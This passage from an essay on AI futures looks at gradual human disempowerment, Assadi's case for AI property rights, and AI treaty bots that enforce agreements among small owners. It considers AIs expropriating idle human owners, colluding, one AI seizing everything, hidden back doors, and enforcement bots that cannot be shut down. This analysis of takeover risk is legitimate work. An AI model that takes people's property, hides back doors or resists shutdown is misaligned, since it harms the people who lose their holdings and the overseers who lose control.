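The estimate depends most on c, the cost of defense relative to the rival's income, and nobody knows what it will be. Defense has a large advantage whether it costs a hundredth of the attacker's income or a ten-thousandth, but the number of units differs a hundredfold between the two. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed an 80% or so chance that defense would have the advantage in a war in space, which leaves the number of units very uncertain even if defense does have the advantage.

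These units have much more income than most owners. In a world of 8 billion people with equal incomes, 0.4% of world income is what 32 million people earn, and 0.004% is what 320,000 people earn. Each person outside the rival's territory could be a separate unit only if defense cost about one three-billionth of the rival's income. Nearly everyone would therefore live in a unit with many other owners, and would keep a share of influence only if whoever ran the unit's defense allowed it.

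### A protector that no longer needs its clients

Rulers have often respected their subjects' rights because they needed the subjects' money and service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove this need even if every AI system does what its operator asks.

States need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. An educated workforce helps a state compete, and a motivated army is easier to raise from people who have political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and they may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their neighbors. If AI does the work, taxes on AI companies fund the state, and AI runs the police and army, the public loses much of its power to refuse.

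Kulveit and colleagues note that labor has received about 60% of American income for over a century. If a government taxed all income at the same rate and every worker went on strike, it would lose at least 60% of its revenue. If AI cut labor's share to 2% and didn't depend on the remaining workers, the same strike would cost the government only 2% of its revenue.

Their main historical evidence is the rentier state, which gets much of its revenue from a source such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens. Such governments can use the money to keep the loyalty of powerful families and the army, and their citizens tend to be less involved in politics. The comparison probably understates the effect of AI, because an oil state still needs officials and soldiers. But oil revenue doesn't always weaken democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so people who secure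 rights while the state still needs them may keep those rights.

Government payments could replace lost wages, but they would make people more dependent on the government. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that distributes most of a country's income gains economic power over its citizens as they lose economic power over it. In the running example, an owner living on such payments would have no holdings of its own to fall back on if the government changed the terms.

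Shah was less worried about a powerful government as long as voters controlled it. Shah saw more danger in a government whose AI-written propaganda was good enough to win every election, however badly it governed. AI surveillance could also make protests easier to prevent. People might then still vote but lose most of what had made governments listen to them between elections.

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labor's and capital's, along with the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes. Tracking these figures could at least give people warning while they still had some bargaining power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress hasn't stopped so far,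 but if it did while governments still needed many workers and soldiers, people would keep much of their leverage.

A protector that doesn't need its clients' labor or taxes may still want something else from them. The United States, for example, defends Palau because of its location. But most people don't own land in a strategic location, and a protector that wants only someone's land may prefer to take it.

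### Why AIs might keep property rights

Guive Assadi (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *The case for AI property rights* that even AIs with no need for human workers would have reason to leave human property alone, provided they could own property themselves.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where everything that isn't federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money, and Alaska couldn't defeat them in a war. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People would work and invest less if they expected to lose what they earned. Property rights are therefore a coordination device, a rule that each owner supports because the others do. An AI with savings would have the same reason to support property rights.

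Soviet Russia shows how much damage abandoning the rule can do. After the Bolsheviks seized factories and grain, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, according to Assadi in an AXRP podcast interview. These figures overstate the effect of the seizures alone, because Russia was also fighting a civil war.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have the right to own property and make contracts. In their models, people and AIs under present law would each do best by trying to disempower the other, even though both would lose heavily from the conflict. As Assadi explains on AXRP, their argument assumes that AIs will still want to hire people, for example to maintain data centers. If AIs no longer wanted to hire people, the argument would become less convincing at the same time as the public lost its leverage over the state. Assadi's own argument is meant to work even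 if people live entirely off what they own.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could take property from owners who produce nothing while still respecting one another's property. The other states have reason to fear Alaska's fate because they resemble Alaska, but a productive AI doesn't resemble an idle human landlord. Assadi answered that newer AIs will make each current AI obsolete, so an AI that helped establish a rule against useless owners would eventually become a useless owner itself.

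This answer depends on AI continuing to improve and on older AIs being unable to keep up by upgrading themselves. Assadi suggested that if AIs could upgrade, perhaps people could too. Filan thought upgrading an AI would probably be easier, because engineers can record its training and examine every part of it, which they can't do with a brain. If Filan is right, AIs may not expect to ever be in the position of the people they rob.

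German history suggests that the fear of being next doesn't always stop states from taking over weaker ones. In 1803, the larger German states absorbed most of the free cities and church lands without any general collapse of property rights. Nassau gained land in that settlement, even though its rulers had good reason to worry about the precedent, and it lost its independence to Prussia in 1866.

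Assadi considers other rules that AIs might adopt. A single AI far more capable than everyone else wouldn't need anyone's trust and could take everything. Assadi thinks this is unlikely because it would require AI to improve itself very rapidly without more computers or outside data, which he gives a 5–10% chance. AIs might instead band together because they coordinate much better than people do. Assadi replies that Amazon is far better organized than someone selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't seize the ice cream. But both are subject to the same government, which would punish Amazon for trying.

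Assadi uses the colonization of Tasmania as an example of what can happen without such ties. European settlers shared no legal system with the Tasmanians, who had far simpler technology, and the settlers killed many of them and took all the land. Assadi expects AIs to be less dangerous if many kinds develop gradually inside organizations that include people. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, and so has an interest in a future where AI advances and people keep their property. The point about gradual change still seems reasonable, but it means that property rights offer the least protection when one group of AIs suddenly gets far ahead.

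Owners could also lose most of their wealth legally. After 30 years, a tax of 3% a year on holdings would leave an owner with only 40% of what it would otherwise have had. Assadi's argument is mainly about total expropriation, and a moderate tax would frighten other owners much less.

Even if nobody takes people's property, it can become a smaller share of the world's wealth. Suppose people and AIs each own half of that wealth and earn 5% a year on it. If AIs reinvest everything and people spend two of those five percentage points on living expenses, people's share falls to 36% after 30 years and about 13% after 100. People would be much richer than before, but AIs would make most decisions about the future.

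### Whether AI could make pools safer

AI might also help small holders build pools that they can trust. Carlsmith separates two problems with competition. In the first, an arms race, both sides would be better off with fewer weapons, and they could agree to this if each believed the other's promise. In the second, one side has an advantage because of what it values. Carlsmith imagines "locusts" that want only to consume resources as fast as possible, and would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy couldn't copy them without destroying it, and the locusts wouldn't want to promise to slow down.

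Believable promises would help a pool a good deal. In Spolaore's model, they would let two allies consume as much as members of a political union without merging. In Garfinkel's model, they would remove the fear of betrayal that reduces allies' expected gain by almost three-quarters.

Easier monitoring would help with free-riding, which left Konrad and Skaperdas's villagers barely better off than they would have been without a common watch. An AI could check whether each member had done its part and report only that, so members might accept inspections they would refuse from human rivals.

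AI negotiators could also make unanimous decisions faster. If each of forty members accepts 90% of proposals, all forty almost never agree on one. If AIs that know each member's concerns could find proposals that each member accepts 99% of the time, all forty would agree 67% of the time, and the league could act without forcing anyone.

These gains depend on members being able to trust the AI, and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that. Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so showing another party an AI's inner workings doesn't prove how it will behave later. Members could jointly build an AI to enforce their agreement, which Assadi calls a treaty bot, but one of them might hide a back door that a less technically skilled member might be unable to find. Inspecting a treaty bot properly costs about the same for a small member as for a large one, so inspection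 is another fixed cost of security. Small members could share the cost of an inspector if they could find one that didn't depend on the same AI supplier.

Better monitoring also helps protectors watch their clients. Large owners can use the same tools to coordinate, perhaps more easily than a pool of small owners can, because copies of an AI serving one owner have fewer conflicting aims to reconcile than AIs serving twenty. A pool can reduce this disadvantage by sharing only its defense and leaving other decisions to each member's own AI.

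Enforcement is harder than monitoring. A treaty bot that can only report violations leaves members to decide whether to act, as members of the Hanseatic League had to. A bot with enough force to make the largest member comply could also overpower any other member, so it would itself be a protector. Members would need a way to shut it down that none of them could use alone. Requiring too many votes could leave a faulty bot in control, while requiring too few could let a large member and a few allies remove it just before breaking the agreement.
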